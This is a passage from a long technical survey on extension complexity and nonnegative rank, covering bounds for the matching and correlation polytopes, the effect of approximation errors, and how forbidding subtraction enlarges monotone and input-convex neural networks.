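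These first bounds were exponential but very weak at ordinary sizes. With the constants that Fiorini, Massar and colleagues quote, the number of parts for M is at least 2^(0.017n)/180. This bound is less than one when n is 40. The best bound before the short counting proof was 1.24ⁿ.

A polytope with exponentially many facets can still have small extension complexity. The permutahedron, whose corners are all the orderings of the numbers 1 to n, has 2ⁿ − 2 facets, but *Markovian protocols and an upper bound on the extension complexity of the matching polytope* (Szusterman, 2026) explains that it is the projection of a polytope with only n² facets. Even the correlation polytope can have small extension complexity if only some pairs of items matter. *Extension Complexity of the Correlation Polytope* (2018) considers a version, called the marginal polytope in machine learning, that records only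 the pairs joined in a given network. Its extension complexity is 2^Θ(t + log n), where t is the treewidth, a measure of how far the network is from being a tree. This is only a fixed power of n for a tree, but it becomes exponential when the interactions are dense.

### An easy problem with an exponential cost

An exponential number of parts can be necessary even for a problem with a fast algorithm, not only for NP-hard problems such as travelling salesman and maximum cut. The perfect matching problem is to divide n people into pairs so as to maximize a total score, given a score for each possible pair. Jack Edmonds found a fast algorithm for it in 1965, but Rothvoss (2013), in *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity*, proved that the polytope of perfect matchings has extension complexity 2^Ω(n). The best previous lower bound was on the order of n².

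*The Exact Bipartite Matching Polytope Has Exponential Extension Complexity* (2022) gives another example. It concerns matchings that pair members of one group with members of another, where some of the possible pairs are coloured red. Requiring an odd number of red pairs makes the extension complexity exponential, although a polynomial-time algorithm still finds the best matching. Without this requirement, n² facets are enough.

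Rectangle covering can't prove the theorem about perfect matching. Most facets of the polytope come from sets U with an odd number of people. Because U is odd, the number of pairs with one person in U and one outside is also odd, so it is at least one. The slack is that number minus one, so it can be 0, 2, 4 and so on.

Any two possible pairs with no person in common define a rectangle, made up of all the matchings that contain both pairs and all the odd sets whose boundary both pairs cross. Every entry in this rectangle has at least two crossing pairs, so none is zero. There are on the order of n⁴ such rectangles, and together they cover every positive entry, so the rectangle-covering bound is at most on the order of n⁴.

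These rectangles don't add up to the slack matrix, however, because they cover the large entries too often.

| Crossing pairs | Slack | Rectangles that contain the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 6 | 21 |
| 501 | 500 | 125,250 |

Scaling all the rectangles by 2/3 would give the right value in the first row but 6.7 instead of 4 in the second. Rothvoss proved that no small set of parts avoids this problem.

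The proof compares the entries with three crossing pairs, where the slack is 2, with those that have 501, where it is 500. Its main lemma states that for every zero-free rectangle,

s₃ ≤ (400/501²) s₅₀₁ + 2^(−δn),

where s₃ is the fraction of all three-crossing entries that the rectangle contains, s₅₀₁ is the corresponding fraction for 501 crossings, and δ is a small positive constant. A rectangle that contains more than a negligible fraction of the first kind must contain at least roughly 600 times that fraction of the second. The slacks themselves differ only by a factor of 250.

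Suppose that r parts add up to the slack matrix. Each part is a weighted mixture of zero-free rectangles, with a total weight of at most n because no slack is larger than n. Applying the lemma to every part and adding the results bounds the average of the three-crossing entries:

2 ≤ (400/501²) × 500 + r × n × 2^(−δn).

The first term on the right is about 0.8, so r must be at least 1.2 × 2^(δn)/n, which is exponential in n.

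The factor of roughly 1/k² in the lemma, where k = 501, comes from counting the triples that can be chosen from k possible crossing pairs. If a large rectangle contained entries for two triples with at most one pair in common, we could usually take an odd set from one and a matching from the other that have a single crossing pair. Their entry would be a zero, which the rectangle can't contain. So any two triples that occur must share at least two pairs, which limits them to about one triple in k². The rest of the proof deals with rectangles that are too small or too irregular for this argument.

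The proof weighs entries by size, so it can work in cases where covering fails. Its general technique is called the hyperplane separation bound, and Part (2026), in *Nonnegative Rank Bounds for the Algebraic Monotone Calculus*, extends it from tables to arrays with more than two indices. Kaibel and Weltge say that their counting argument seems to be of little use for matching.

The constant δ is too small to give a useful number for any ordinary n. The best upper bound for perfect matching is n³ × 2^(n/2), or about 1.41ⁿ ignoring the power of n. If some people may stay unpaired, the best upper bound is about n³ × 1.5ⁿ. Szusterman proved it in 2026, and it was the first bound for this case to grow more slowly than 2ⁿ. The matching theorem also raised the lower bound for the travelling salesman problem from 2^Ω(√n) to 2^Ω(n), because a reduction turns matching into a travelling salesman problem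 of proportional size.

### Almost the largest gap possible

A subset table with N rows needs at least N^(log₂ 1.5) parts, or about N^0.585. Kwan and colleagues come close to the maximum of N. They construct an N×N table with rank N^o(1) and nonnegative rank N^(1 − o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as N grows. The rank grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N, and the nonnegative rank grows almost as fast as N.

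The construction again uses subsets, this time of r = log₂ N items. Let m be √r, rounded up. The entry for subsets a and b is the product of (|a ∩ b| − q)² over all multiples q of m from 0 to r. With 16 items, for example, m is 4 and the entry is zero exactly when the overlap is 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16. More zeros leave less room for zero-free rectangles, but the zeros are arranged so regularly that the rank stays low. Each entry is a polynomial of degree about 2√r in the products aᵢbᵢ, and each term contributes at most one to the rank. The rank is therefore at most r^O(√r), which is N^o(1).

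For the lower bound, Kwan and colleagues show that at least a quarter of the N² entries are positive. In a zero-free rectangle, no overlap is a multiple of m. Jiří Sgall's theorem on families of sets with restricted overlaps implies that such a rectangle has at most N^(1 + o(1)) entries, so covering all the positive entries takes at least N^(1 − o(1)) rectangles.

This result is about the limit of very large tables. The proof's lower bound on the number of parts exceeds its upper bound on the rank only when the table has more than 2^600 rows. For the simpler subset table, 1,024 rows are enough.

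In the subset table the rank is about n²/2, so the number of parts is exponential in the square root of the rank. The gap is larger for most polytopes whose corners have only 0 and 1 as coordinates. *Extension Complexity of Independent Set Polytopes* (2016) cites an earlier counting argument by Rothvoss, which shows that most such polytopes in d dimensions have extension complexity 2^Ω(d). Their slack matrices have rank d + 1, so the number of parts is exponential in the rank itself.

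The gap is more limited for tables that contain only zeros and ones. Such a table has at most 2^d different rows if its rank is d, and repeated rows need no extra parts. General tables have no similar limit, as the polygons of rank three show. *On the Binary Rank of Matrices with Constant Real Rank* (Parnas, 2026) proves that zero-one tables of rank three, four and five never need more than 4, 6 and 9 parts, even when the parts may contain only zeros and ones. For large d, the best upper bound is 2^O(√d). The known examples are well below this bound. According to a survey, *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank* (Parnas, 2026), their gap is only quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the rank but slower than exponentially. The log-rank conjecture, an open problem about communication between two computers, would imply that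 the gap is at most quasi-polynomial for every zero-one table.

### The ceiling

The nonnegative rank never exceeds the table's number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, so the gaps above are large relative to the rank but not relative to the number of measured coordinates. The subset table for n = 40 needs 11 million parts, but it has about a trillion rows.

Suppose a layer has 768 neurons with nonnegative activations. However many inputs we record, 768 parts are enough, one for each neuron. If the activations have rank 50, forbidding subtraction can multiply the number of dimensions by at most 768/50, or about 15. If they have full rank, it adds none. But the 768 parts that guarantee this limit are the individual neurons, which may be polysemantic.

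Such a layer is also too small for the exponential growth to appear. The largest subset table with at most 768 rows covers nine items and has 512 rows and rank 46. The counting argument guarantees only that this table needs at least 39 parts, while its rank already requires at least 46.

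## Does the gap survive when small errors are allowed?

The lower bounds so far apply only to factorizations that reproduce a table exactly, which no interpretability tool does. The published SAE for GPT-2, for example, captures 93% of the variance in the activations. Exact bounds can also depend on tiny differences between entries. The counting argument for the subset table relies on the table's zeros, and if every zero were raised to one millionth, a single rectangle would cover the whole table. If a few parts were always enough to approximate the table closely, we could conclude little about learned representations from the exponential bounds.

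### Three kinds of tolerance

The approximate nonnegative rank of a table M is the smallest nonnegative rank of any table N that is close enough to M. The approximate rank has the same definition, with rank in place of nonnegative rank. A fair comparison uses the same tolerance for both, because allowing errors usually lowers the rank too. "Close enough" can mean several things:

- Error per entry: no entry of N differs from the same entry of M by more than ε. Göös, Kiefer and Yuan (2021), in *Lower Bounds for Unambiguous Automata via Communication Complexity*, use this definition. When entries vary widely in size, the limit can instead be ε times the largest entry.
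- Average squared error: the squared differences are small on average, so a few entries may be badly wrong.
- A multiplicative factor: a linear program for a maximization problem never gives less than the true optimum, and never more than ρ times it.

Braun, Fiorini and colleagues (2012), in *Approximation Limits of Linear Programs (Beyond Hierarchies)*, express approximation within a multiplicative factor ρ in terms of nonnegative rank. Suppose the polytope P has the origin inside it, and we accept any polytope that contains P and fits inside ρP. Each inequality a·x ≤ b of P becomes a·x ≤ ρb, so every slack in that row grows by (ρ − 1)b. The nonnegative rank of the resulting slack matrix is the fewest facets that a polytope, possibly of higher dimension, needs to project onto one we accept.

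For any single table M, the gap survives if the tolerance is small enough, as *Border Ranks of Positive and Invariant Tensor Decompositions* (2023) points out. If tables that factor into r parts came arbitrarily close to M, M would also factor into r parts. The important question is how large the error can be before the extra dimensions are no longer needed.

### Errors that remove the cost

For a table of fixed rank r, allowing any fixed error tolerance ε > 0 bounds the nonnegative rank needed, regardless of the table's size. To show this, we scale each column so that its largest entry is one, then go through the columns in order, keeping each one that differs from every column already kept by more than ε in some entry. All the columns lie in an r-dimensional space, and comparing volumes shows that we keep at most (1 + 2/ε)ʳ of them. We then replace each remaining column with the nearest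 kept one and undo the scaling. This changes no entry by more than ε times the largest entry in its column, and the new table's nonnegative rank is at most the number of kept columns. Scaling the columns to length one instead gives the same bound for average squared error.

This bound is crude. It is 9,261 parts for rank three and an error of 10%, and for rank 50 it is far larger than any real table. Round shapes allow much better approximations. The corners of a regular N-sided polygon drawn around a circle extend beyond the circle by a fraction 1/cos(π/N) − 1 of the radius. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives this formula for a construction by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, which obtains the polygon by repeated folding. With N = 4,096, the error is about three ten-millionths of the radius, and the folded description needs at most 2 log₂ 4,096 = 24 inequalities.

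The same saving is possible for data of rank three. If a polygon's corners are a million random points on a circle, its slack matrix needs on the order of √1,000,000 = 1,000 parts. But the polygon's edges almost certainly stay within a hundred-millionth of a radius of the circle, so the same 24 inequalities describe the polygon almost perfectly. Raising each slack by less than one millionth of the radius therefore reduces the number of parts to at most 24.

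In d dimensions, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski group the coordinates in pairs, approximate the length of each pair with the disc construction, and repeat this on the resulting lengths until one remains. This approximates a round ball with O(d log(1/ε)) inequalities. *On polyhedral approximations of the positive semidefinite cone* (Fawzi, 2018) notes that without the extra variables, a polytope this close to the ball needs a number of corners exponential in d. However, *On the Exponential Circuit Imbalance of the Ben-Tal Nemirovski Approximation* (2026) proves that the constraints for the disc become exponentially ill-conditioned as the number of folds grows, and conjectures that every accurate approximation of the disc has a similar problem.

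Even the subset table needs far fewer nonnegative parts if the error may be a small fraction of the largest entry. When two subsets share k items, their entry is 1 + k(k − 1) − k, and only the last term is subtracted. For 40 items, dropping that term leaves 781 nonnegative parts, while the exact table needs at least 11 million. No entry changes by more than 40, and the largest entry is 39² = 1,521, so the error is at most about 2.6% of the largest entry. *Approximating Rectangles by Juntas and Weakly-Exponential Lower Bounds for LP Relaxations* (2016) describes tables from constraint problems that behave similarly. Their rank is small and their approximate nonnegative rank is roughly n^O(log(1/ε)), also small, but their exact nonnegative rank is far higher.

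### Why adding a constant doesn't help

Dropping the term −k also raises entries from 0 to 1 for subsets that share one item, which gives them the same value as entries for disjoint subsets. So many parts are required because these two kinds of entry must have different values.

Suppose we add a constant c to every entry. The table then has no zeros, so covering arguments no longer work. Braun and colleagues nevertheless prove that the nonnegative rank is still 2^Ω(n) for any fixed c. Their main lemma concerns subsets with about n/4 items. It states that for every part and every δ between 0 and 1,

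(1 − δ) × (average over disjoint pairs) ≤ (average over pairs sharing one item) + (largest value) × 2^(−Ω(δ²n)).

So a part can't be much larger on average on the disjoint pairs than on the others, except by an exponentially small amount. With c = 1, the table's averages on these two groups are 2 and 1. If r parts add up to the table and δ = 1/4, adding their inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1 + 2r × 2^(−Ω(n)), so r must be exponential in n. The constant c raises both averages equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

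The lemma also covers errors in individual entries. If every error is at most ε, one of the two averages is at least 1 − ε and the other is at most ε, so the number of parts remains exponential for any fixed ε below 1/2. But the proof's constants are weak, so even without errors its bound exceeds the rank only when there are more than 800 items.

Adding a constant that grows with n can close the gap. If we add n to every entry of the subset table, each entry becomes 1 + k(k − 1) + (n − k), where n − k counts the items that the two subsets do not share. This count can be written without subtraction, because an unshared item is either missing from a or in a but missing from b. Collecting terms gives 1 + n(n + 1)/2 nonnegative parts, which is exactly the rank of the original table.

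Part finds that the constant's size has a similar effect when the constant is subtracted. One of Part's arrays lists the number of constraints each assignment violates in a contradictory system built on a network with n nodes. After subtracting a fixed number between 0 and 1 from every entry, the array needs 2^Ω(n) parts, but after subtracting 2^(−Θ(n log n)), it needs only O(n³).

### Clique and other approximate linear programs

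Shifted subset tables come up in the clique problem, which is the problem of finding the largest group of nodes in a network that are all joined to one another. Braun and colleagues encode this problem so that a linear program with approximation factor ρ corresponds to adding ρ − 1 to every entry in the table. *An Information Complexity Approach to Extended Formulations* (Braverman and Moitra, 2014) then extended the lower bound to almost the whole range of approximation factors.

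| Approximation factor for n nodes | Size of the linear program | Source |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2n² is enough | Braun and colleagues |
| n^(1/2 − ε) | at least 2^Ω(n^(2ε)) | Braun and colleagues |
| n^(1 − ε) | at least 2^Ω(n^ε) | Braverman and Moitra |

The program in the first row only requires each variable to lie between 0 and 1, so it contains almost no information about cliques. The lower bounds apply only to linear programs that use this encoding. Fiorini and colleagues contrast these bounds with a theorem by Johan Håstad, which rules out the factor n^(1 − ε) for every fast algorithm but depends on an unproven assumption.

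Approximation affects other problems very differently. For the travelling salesman problem, a linear program of polynomial size estimates the length of the shortest trip to within a factor of 3/2, provided no direct route is longer than a detour. For maximum cut with arbitrary weights, no approximation factor helps, however large, because many facets of the cut polytope pass through the origin. Those facets have b equal to zero, so enlarging the polytope doesn't change their slacks.

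Not every round shape is as cheap as the ball, either. Fawzi studies density matrices, which describe the states of a quantum system. For two-by-two matrices with real entries they form a disc. For n-by-n matrices, any polytope that approximates them to within a fixed proportion has extension complexity at least e^(c√n), for some positive constant c. The proof uses a table whose rows and columns are lists x and y of n signs, each +1 or −1, with entries

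(1 − ε)(x·y)²/n + ε.

The table has rank at most 1 + n(n − 1)/2. Its average entry is one, so a constant shift of ε = 1/3 is a substantial error. Even with that error allowed, the table needs e^(c√n) parts.

### Reducing the error can be expensive

For tables of zeros and ones, the ordinary approximate rank changes only moderately when the tolerance shrinks. Suppose a table N of rank m is within 1/4 of such a table in every entry. Replacing each entry x of N with 3x² − 2x³ moves values near zero closer to zero and values near one closer to one. The new table has rank at most m² + m³, and a few repetitions reduce the error below any fixed level. This method doesn't work for nonnegative factorizations, because subtracting 2x³ introduces negative entries into the factors.

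Göös and colleagues prove that no other method works as well. Some zero-one tables can be approximated with at most m parts if each entry may be off by 1/4, but need m^Ω̃(log m) parts if each entry may be off by only 0.00001, where the tilde hides factors of log log m. At the smaller error, the approximate rank of these tables is still at most a fixed power of m. So the gap is at least quasi-polynomial even when both factorizations are allowed small errors.

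The general tool for such tables is the smooth rectangle bound. Nonnegative weights are assigned to rectangles so that the weights covering each 1 sum to between 1 − ε and 1, and those covering each 0 sum to at most ε. The bound is the logarithm of the smallest possible total weight. Gillat Kol and colleagues showed that it equals the logarithm of the approximate nonnegative rank, up to a constant factor and a small additive term. The smallest total weight is the optimal value of a linear program, so any lower bound on it has a checkable certificate.

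### Average squared error

Of the three tolerances, average squared error is the closest to what SAE training minimizes, which is the average squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction. There are far fewer lower bounds for it than for the other two.

*Approximate tensor decompositions* (De las Cuevas, Klingler and Netzer, 2020) shows that if a table's entries have a bounded sum, the number of parts needed for a fixed total squared error does not depend on the table's size. A sampling argument explains why. If the entries sum to one, we can treat them as probabilities, draw s cells at random and add 1/s to a blank table for each draw. Each draw adds at most one part, and the expected sum of squared errors is at most 1/s. However, the entries of a large table with a fixed sum are usually tiny. If a 1,000 × 1,000 table has equal entries that sum to one, their squares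 add up to one millionth, so a blank table is already a good approximation by this measure. The theorem therefore does not establish that the gap disappears for SAEs, which have to keep their error small relative to the variance of the activations, a much harder requirement.

By that stricter standard, the subset table still needs few dimensions. For 40 items, the 781 parts left after dropping −k capture 94% of the variance around the row averages, about the same share as the GPT-2 SAE captures of its layer. The lower bound depends on pairs that share one item or none, but these make up only about 0.014% of the table, so errors on them barely affect the average squared error.

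The gap survives in the table of signs, where the difficulty is spread evenly over all the entries. Without any shift, the entries are (x·y)²/n. Their variation around the average of one consists entirely of products of two signs from x with the matching two from y. Any approximation that captures a fixed share of the variance must be correlated with this variation. Hypercontractivity, the inequality behind Fawzi's proof, limits how strongly a nonnegative function of n signs can depend on pairs of signs. Applied to each part of the approximation, it shows that r parts together can have a correlation of at most a constant times (log r)²/n. So r must be at least e^(c√n), even if the approximation misses most of the variance, while an exact factorization with subtraction is possible with about n²/2 dimensions.

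The exponential gap can therefore survive the kind of error an SAE makes, but only in very large tables. With 93% of the variance captured, this argument gives a bound above the rank only when n is in the thousands, and the full table has 2ⁿ rows, far more than the number of neurons in any layer.

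## What does a neural network lose if it may not subtract?

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. If no weight may be negative, no neuron can cancel another's contribution, just as no part can cancel another in a nonnegative factorization. Extension complexity, which is itself a nonnegative rank, limits how small such a network can be. For some functions, forbidding negative weights raises the number of neurons needed from polynomial to exponential.

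### Optimization as a function

Optimizing over a polytope P means taking a list of scores c and finding the point of P with the highest total score. That highest score depends on c, and the support function of P describes how:

h_P(c) = the maximum of c·x over all points x in P.

Some corner always attains the maximum, so h_P is the largest of finitely many weighted sums of the scores, one sum per corner. It is therefore convex and piecewise linear. For the unit square, it is the largest of 0, c₁, c₂ and c₁ + c₂, which equals max(0, c₁) + max(0, c₂).

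The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard choice in neural networks, so two ReLU neurons can compute the support function of the square. A maxout neuron outputs the larger of two weighted sums. Networks of either kind can compute the support function of any polytope if they have enough neurons. Three ReLU neurons can replace one maxout neuron, so the choice between them hardly matters as long as negative weights are allowed.

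A ReLU network computes the larger of a and b as b + max(0, a − b), which needs a negative weight to subtract b. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that ReLU networks without negative weights can't compute the maximum of n numbers, or even approximate it. If negative weights are allowed only on connections from the input, a ReLU network can compute the maximum, but needs depth n − 1. With negative weights everywhere, two hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function, including the maximum, according to *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026). Maxout neurons take maxima directly, so lower bounds for maxout networks measure a loss beyond the difficulty of computing maxima.

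### Networks that only add evidence

A monotone network has no negative weights, so raising an input cannot lower the output. An input-convex network allows negative weights only on connections from the input, and its output is always a convex function of the input. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (Hertrich and Loho, 2024) shows that the two kinds need the same number of maxout neurons to compute a monotone function.

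The argument for calling monotone networks interpretable is that, as *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) puts it, their neurons can only increase the evidence for an answer. Someone who finds an active neuron doesn't have to check whether a later layer reverses its effect. Monotonicity guarantees only this, so a neuron can still respond to several unrelated concepts, and its weights don't show what it represents.

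### From a network to a linear program

Hertrich and Loho prove that the number of maxout neurons in a monotone or input-convex network that computes h_P is at least half the extension complexity of P. The bound is on the total number of neurons across all layers, not the width of one layer.

The proof turns the network into a linear program with a variable y_v for each neuron v. If the neuron outputs the larger of two weighted sums A and B, we write the inequalities y_v ≥ A and y_v ≥ B, with earlier neurons' variables in place of their outputs. A network of s neurons gives 2s inequalities. We call the output neuron's variable t.

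These inequalities allow exactly the pairs (c, t) with t ≥ h_P(c). Any such pair is possible, because we can set every other variable to its neuron's true output. Conversely, no variable can be lower than its neuron's true output, because the weights are nonnegative and so raising the variables of earlier neurons can never lower the later sums. By duality, the set of allowed pairs has the same extension complexity as P, so that complexity is at most 2s.

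The argument fails if a weight between neurons is negative. For example, the smaller of a and b is a + b − max(a, b), which corresponds to the inequalities y ≥ a, y ≥ b and t ≥ a + b − y. These put no upper limit on y, so t can be as low as we like. Negative weights on the inputs don't cause this problem, because the inputs are fixed numbers.

A monotone or input-convex network needs 2^Ω(n) neurons to compute the best total score of a matching among n people. This follows from Rothvoss's proof that the matching polytope has exponential extension complexity. Hertrich and Loho also show that if the network may overestimate the score by a fraction ε, the bound becomes 2^Ω(min(n, 1/ε)). For a fixed error such as 10%, this bound stops growing with n, so the exponential lower bound is proved only for errors that shrink as n grows.

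Extension complexity can also greatly underestimate the number of neurons needed. The assignment problem, which matches n workers to n jobs, has a polytope with extension complexity n². But *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, 2026) proves that monotone and input-convex networks need 2^Ω(n) neurons for this problem.

### A first exponential gap

These lower bounds don't show that subtraction helps, because a network with subtraction might need just as many neurons. Hertrich and Stargalla found the first function for which a network with subtraction provably needs exponentially fewer neurons. Its inputs are scores for the possible arrows between n nodes. Every node except the last must choose one arrow to another node, so that following the arrows always leads to the last node. The function's output is the highest total score that the chosen arrows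 can have.

With three nodes, write x₁₂ for the score of the arrow from node 1 to node 2, and so on. There are three valid choices, because nodes 1 and 2 may not point at each other. The network first computes y = max(x₁₂, x₁₃), the best arrow out of node 1, and then outputs

y + max(x₂₃, x₂₁ + x₁₃ − y).

Adding y to both options and taking the larger gives the largest of the three valid totals, x₁₂ + x₂₃, x₁₃ + x₂₃ and x₂₁ + x₁₃. If node 2 points to node 1, node 1 must point to node 3, even when its other arrow scores higher, so the network subtracts y and adds x₁₃. For larger n, it removes one node at a time in the same way, using about n³/3 maxout neurons.

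For the lower bound, Hertrich and Stargalla show that a small network without subtraction would build all the valid choices from a few families. Each family splits the nodes into two groups, neither much smaller than a third of the total, and combines every option for the first group with every option for the second. If one option had node i pointing to node j in the other group, and another had j pointing to i, some combination would contain both arrows and form a cycle, which would make it invalid. Each family therefore lacks at least two ninths of all arrows, so it contains only an exponentially small share of the valid choices.

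For 200 nodes, the network with subtraction has about 2.6 million neurons, while the proof implies that a network without it needs almost 6 billion. For 100 nodes, the lower bound is still below the size of the network with subtraction, so the proof does not establish a gap at that size.

This polytope has polynomial extension complexity, so a small linear program solves the problem even though no small monotone network does. Something other than nonnegative rank must cause the gap.

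### The difference of two linear programs

To find lower bounds for networks that can subtract, Hertrich and Loho allow the linear programs to subtract too. The sum P + Q of two polytopes consists of every point of P added to every point of Q, and the support functions add in the same way. So if P + Q = R, then h_P = h_R − h_Q, and we can optimize over P by solving one linear program for R and another for Q, then subtracting the results. The virtual extension complexity of P is the smallest total cost of such a pair:

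vxc(P) = the minimum of xc(Q) + xc(R) over all polytopes Q and R with P + Q = R,

where xc is the ordinary extension complexity. It is never larger than xc(P), since Q can be a single point.

Hertrich and Loho prove that if a network with s maxout neurons computes h_P, then vxc(P) is at most 4s, whatever the network's weights. They first rewrite the network as the difference of two monotone networks of the same size. For a ReLU neuron, they use the identity max(a − b, 0) = max(a, b) − b, which moves a subtraction from inside the neuron to outside it. The neurons that use its output then absorb the subtraction into their own weights. Repeating this from the input onwards leaves a single subtraction at the output. Each of the two monotone networks then becomes a linear program with 2s inequalities, for a total of 4s.

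The subset table with exponential nonnegative rank is also a difference of two tables with low nonnegative rank. But that doesn't show that its polytope has low virtual extension complexity, because Hertrich and Loho know of no counterpart to Yannakakis's theorem that would connect such differences to virtual extension complexity. In 2024 they had no example of a polytope whose virtual extension complexity was provably smaller than its extension complexity.

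### Leaving an odd group

Black and colleagues found one in October 2026, with an exponential gap. The proofs came from discussions with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the four mathematicians then simplified them.

Each pair among an even number n of people has a score. The task is to link some pairs so that the total score is as high as possible and at least one resulting group has an odd number of members. The polytope has one corner for each allowed set of links.

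Links with negative scores are never worth keeping, because if removing one splits an odd group in two, one of the pieces is still odd. So we can replace negative scores with zero. The best choice is then to pick some odd set of people, remove every link between them and the others, and keep the rest. The support function is therefore the sum of the resulting scores minus τ, where τ is the smallest total score of the links we must remove to separate the people into two odd sets.

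The polytope's extension complexity is exponential because a small linear program for it would give a small linear program for odd cuts, and Rothvoss's matching theorem rules that out.

A network with subtraction can compute τ in three steps.

1. For every two people u and v, it finds the cheapest cut that separates them, whether or not the sides are odd. By a classical theorem this equals the largest flow that the links can carry from u to v. Hertrich and Sering (2021), in *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation*, had already built networks for this. Each has size O(n⁶) here, so all pairs together take O(n⁸).
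2. For each person, it sorts the costs of the n − 1 cuts from the others in increasing order. Comparing two numbers takes one ReLU, since the smaller of a and b is a − max(a − b, 0) and the larger is b + max(a − b, 0).
3. For each person, it adds and subtracts the sorted costs in turn: first minus second plus third, and so on. The smallest of the n results is τ.

Suppose four people A, B, C and D stand in a row, with scores of 5 for A–B, 1 for B–C, 4 for C–D and zero for every other pair.

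| Person | Cheapest cuts from the others, sorted | Alternating sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 5 | 5 |
| B | 1, 1, 5 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1, 4 | 4 |
| D | 1, 1, 4 | 4 |

The smallest cut has weight 1, but it leaves two groups of two. The alternating sums cancel it and give τ = 4, the weight of the cut that separates D from the rest. The best total score is 10 − 4 = 6.

The general argument puts two people in the same cluster if the cost of separating them is at least a chosen threshold. As the threshold rises from zero, the clusters split until everyone is alone. Cuts with cost below τ have an even number of people on each side, so every cluster is even up to τ. Above τ, at least one cluster is always odd. A person's cluster switches between even and odd whenever the threshold passes one of that person's sorted costs, so the alternating sum is the total length of the threshold ranges where the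 cluster is even. This sum is at least τ for everyone and exactly τ for at least one person. We can find such a person by starting with an odd cluster just above τ and moving to an odd piece each time it splits.

So a network of size O(n⁸) can compute the support function if subtraction is allowed, while every monotone or input-convex network for it needs 2^Ω(n) neurons. Unlike in the example with arrows, the lower bound here follows from extension complexity, so the gap comes from nonnegative rank. Black and colleagues believe that a pair of linear programs of total size O(n⁴) exists. Their result concerns exact computation for all possible scores, and its lower bound has the same tiny constant as the matching theorem.

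### Where subtraction doesn't help, or may not

| Function to compute | Neurons with subtraction | Neurons without (monotone or input-convex) |
|---|---|---|
| Best arrows to the last node | O(n³) | 2^Ω(n) |
| Best links with an odd group | O(n⁸) | 2^Ω(n) |
| Best assignment of workers to jobs | unknown | 2^Ω(n) |
| Best matching among n people | unknown | 2^Ω(n) |
| Best basis, for almost all matroids | 2^Ω(n) | 2^Ω(n) |

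A matroid is a system of allowed sets in which a greedy method always finds a basis, meaning a largest allowed set, with the highest total score. The method goes through the elements from the highest score to the lowest and adds each one that the rules permit. Although this method is simple, Black and colleagues prove that for almost every matroid on n elements, a neural network needs exponentially many neurons to do this optimization, even with subtraction.

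The proof works by counting. The number of matroids on n elements grows doubly exponentially with n. A polytope with small virtual extension complexity has a short formula that identifies the points outside it, so there are too few such polytopes to cover most matroids. The formulas may contain real numbers with unlimited digits, but a theorem by Pavel Hrubeš shows that this doesn't let them describe many more polytopes.

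The result also rules out an approach that had looked promising. For every matroid polytope P there is a polytope Q such that P + Q is the permutahedron, which has extension complexity of order n log n. If Q also had small extension complexity, vxc(P) would be small. Hertrich and Loho could not rule out that Q's extension complexity was as large as P's. The result implies that it is exponential for almost all matroids.

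The gap is much smaller for polygons, because one linear program of size O(n^(2/3)) is enough for any polygon with n corners. Two linear programs can reduce the size to Θ(√n), which is the best possible. To achieve this, Black and colleagues add to the polygon P a greatly enlarged polygon Q with about √n corners, which divides the corners of the sum into about √n groups of manageable size. Ignoring constant factors, using two linear programs instead of one improves the worst case by a factor of at most n^(1/6), which is 10 for a million corners.

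For matching, nobody knows whether a small network with subtraction exists that takes the scores as real numbers, even in the simpler case of workers and jobs. Fast algorithms for both problems are decades old, but they don't automatically give small networks of this kind. Hertrich and Loho explain that a network of polynomial size can imitate any fast algorithm on inputs written as zeros and ones, but these networks are usually very sensitive to single digits.

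### Valiant's polynomials

Long before these networks, *Negation Can Be Exponentially Powerful* (Valiant, 1980) showed that subtraction can save exponentially many steps in programs that build polynomials by addition and multiplication. Its example uses a triangular grid with n points on each side and one variable for each edge. The polynomial is a sum with one term for each perfect matching of the grid, and each term is the product of the variables on that matching's edges. Every coefficient is 1, so the polynomial can be computed without subtraction.

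A program that computes Valiant's polynomial without subtraction needs at least cⁿ steps, for some constant c greater than one. A polynomial number of steps is enough if subtraction is allowed, because the polynomial is the square root of a determinant, which can be computed quickly. Valiant noted that a single subtraction suffices, since any program can keep separate positive and negative totals and subtract them at the end, which makes it at most six times as long. So there are polynomials Q = P + R for which, without subtraction, Q and R are easy to build but P is exponentially hard. Black and colleagues' polytopes have the same structure.

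Valiant's theorem didn't settle the question for networks. Replacing addition with maximum and multiplication with addition turns a program that only adds and multiplies into a monotone network. The same translation turns division into the network's subtraction, but has no counterpart for the program's own subtraction. Hertrich and Stargalla built their small network for the arrows problem by translating a program that divides but never subtracts.

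*Negations are powerful even in small depth* (Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest version of Valiant's result. A three-layer circuit of size O(n³) can compute its polynomial in n variables, but a circuit without subtraction needs size 2^Ω(n). The polynomial's coefficients, like the entries of the subset table, have the form (m − 1)², where m is a count, and the proof uses Kaibel and Weltge's version of the lower bound for that table. For logic circuits, *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (2025) similarly proves that deciding whether every worker can have a job takes exponentially many gates if only AND and OR are allowed. A polynomial number is enough if NOT gates are allowed too.

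### Moving every subtraction to the end

Every network is the difference of two monotone networks, each the same size as the original, so allowing one subtraction at the output only doubles the size instead of increasing it exponentially. A person could read the first network as the evidence for an answer and the second as the evidence against it, which seems almost as interpretable as a single monotone network.

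Zimmermann and Loho tried this on two trained image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. Nothing cancels inside the two parts, so their activations tend to explode in deep networks, while the difference between them stays the same. The evidence for an answer and the evidence against it can both be enormous and almost equal. Zimmermann and Loho had to shift or rescale the activations repeatedly to keep the calculation stable.

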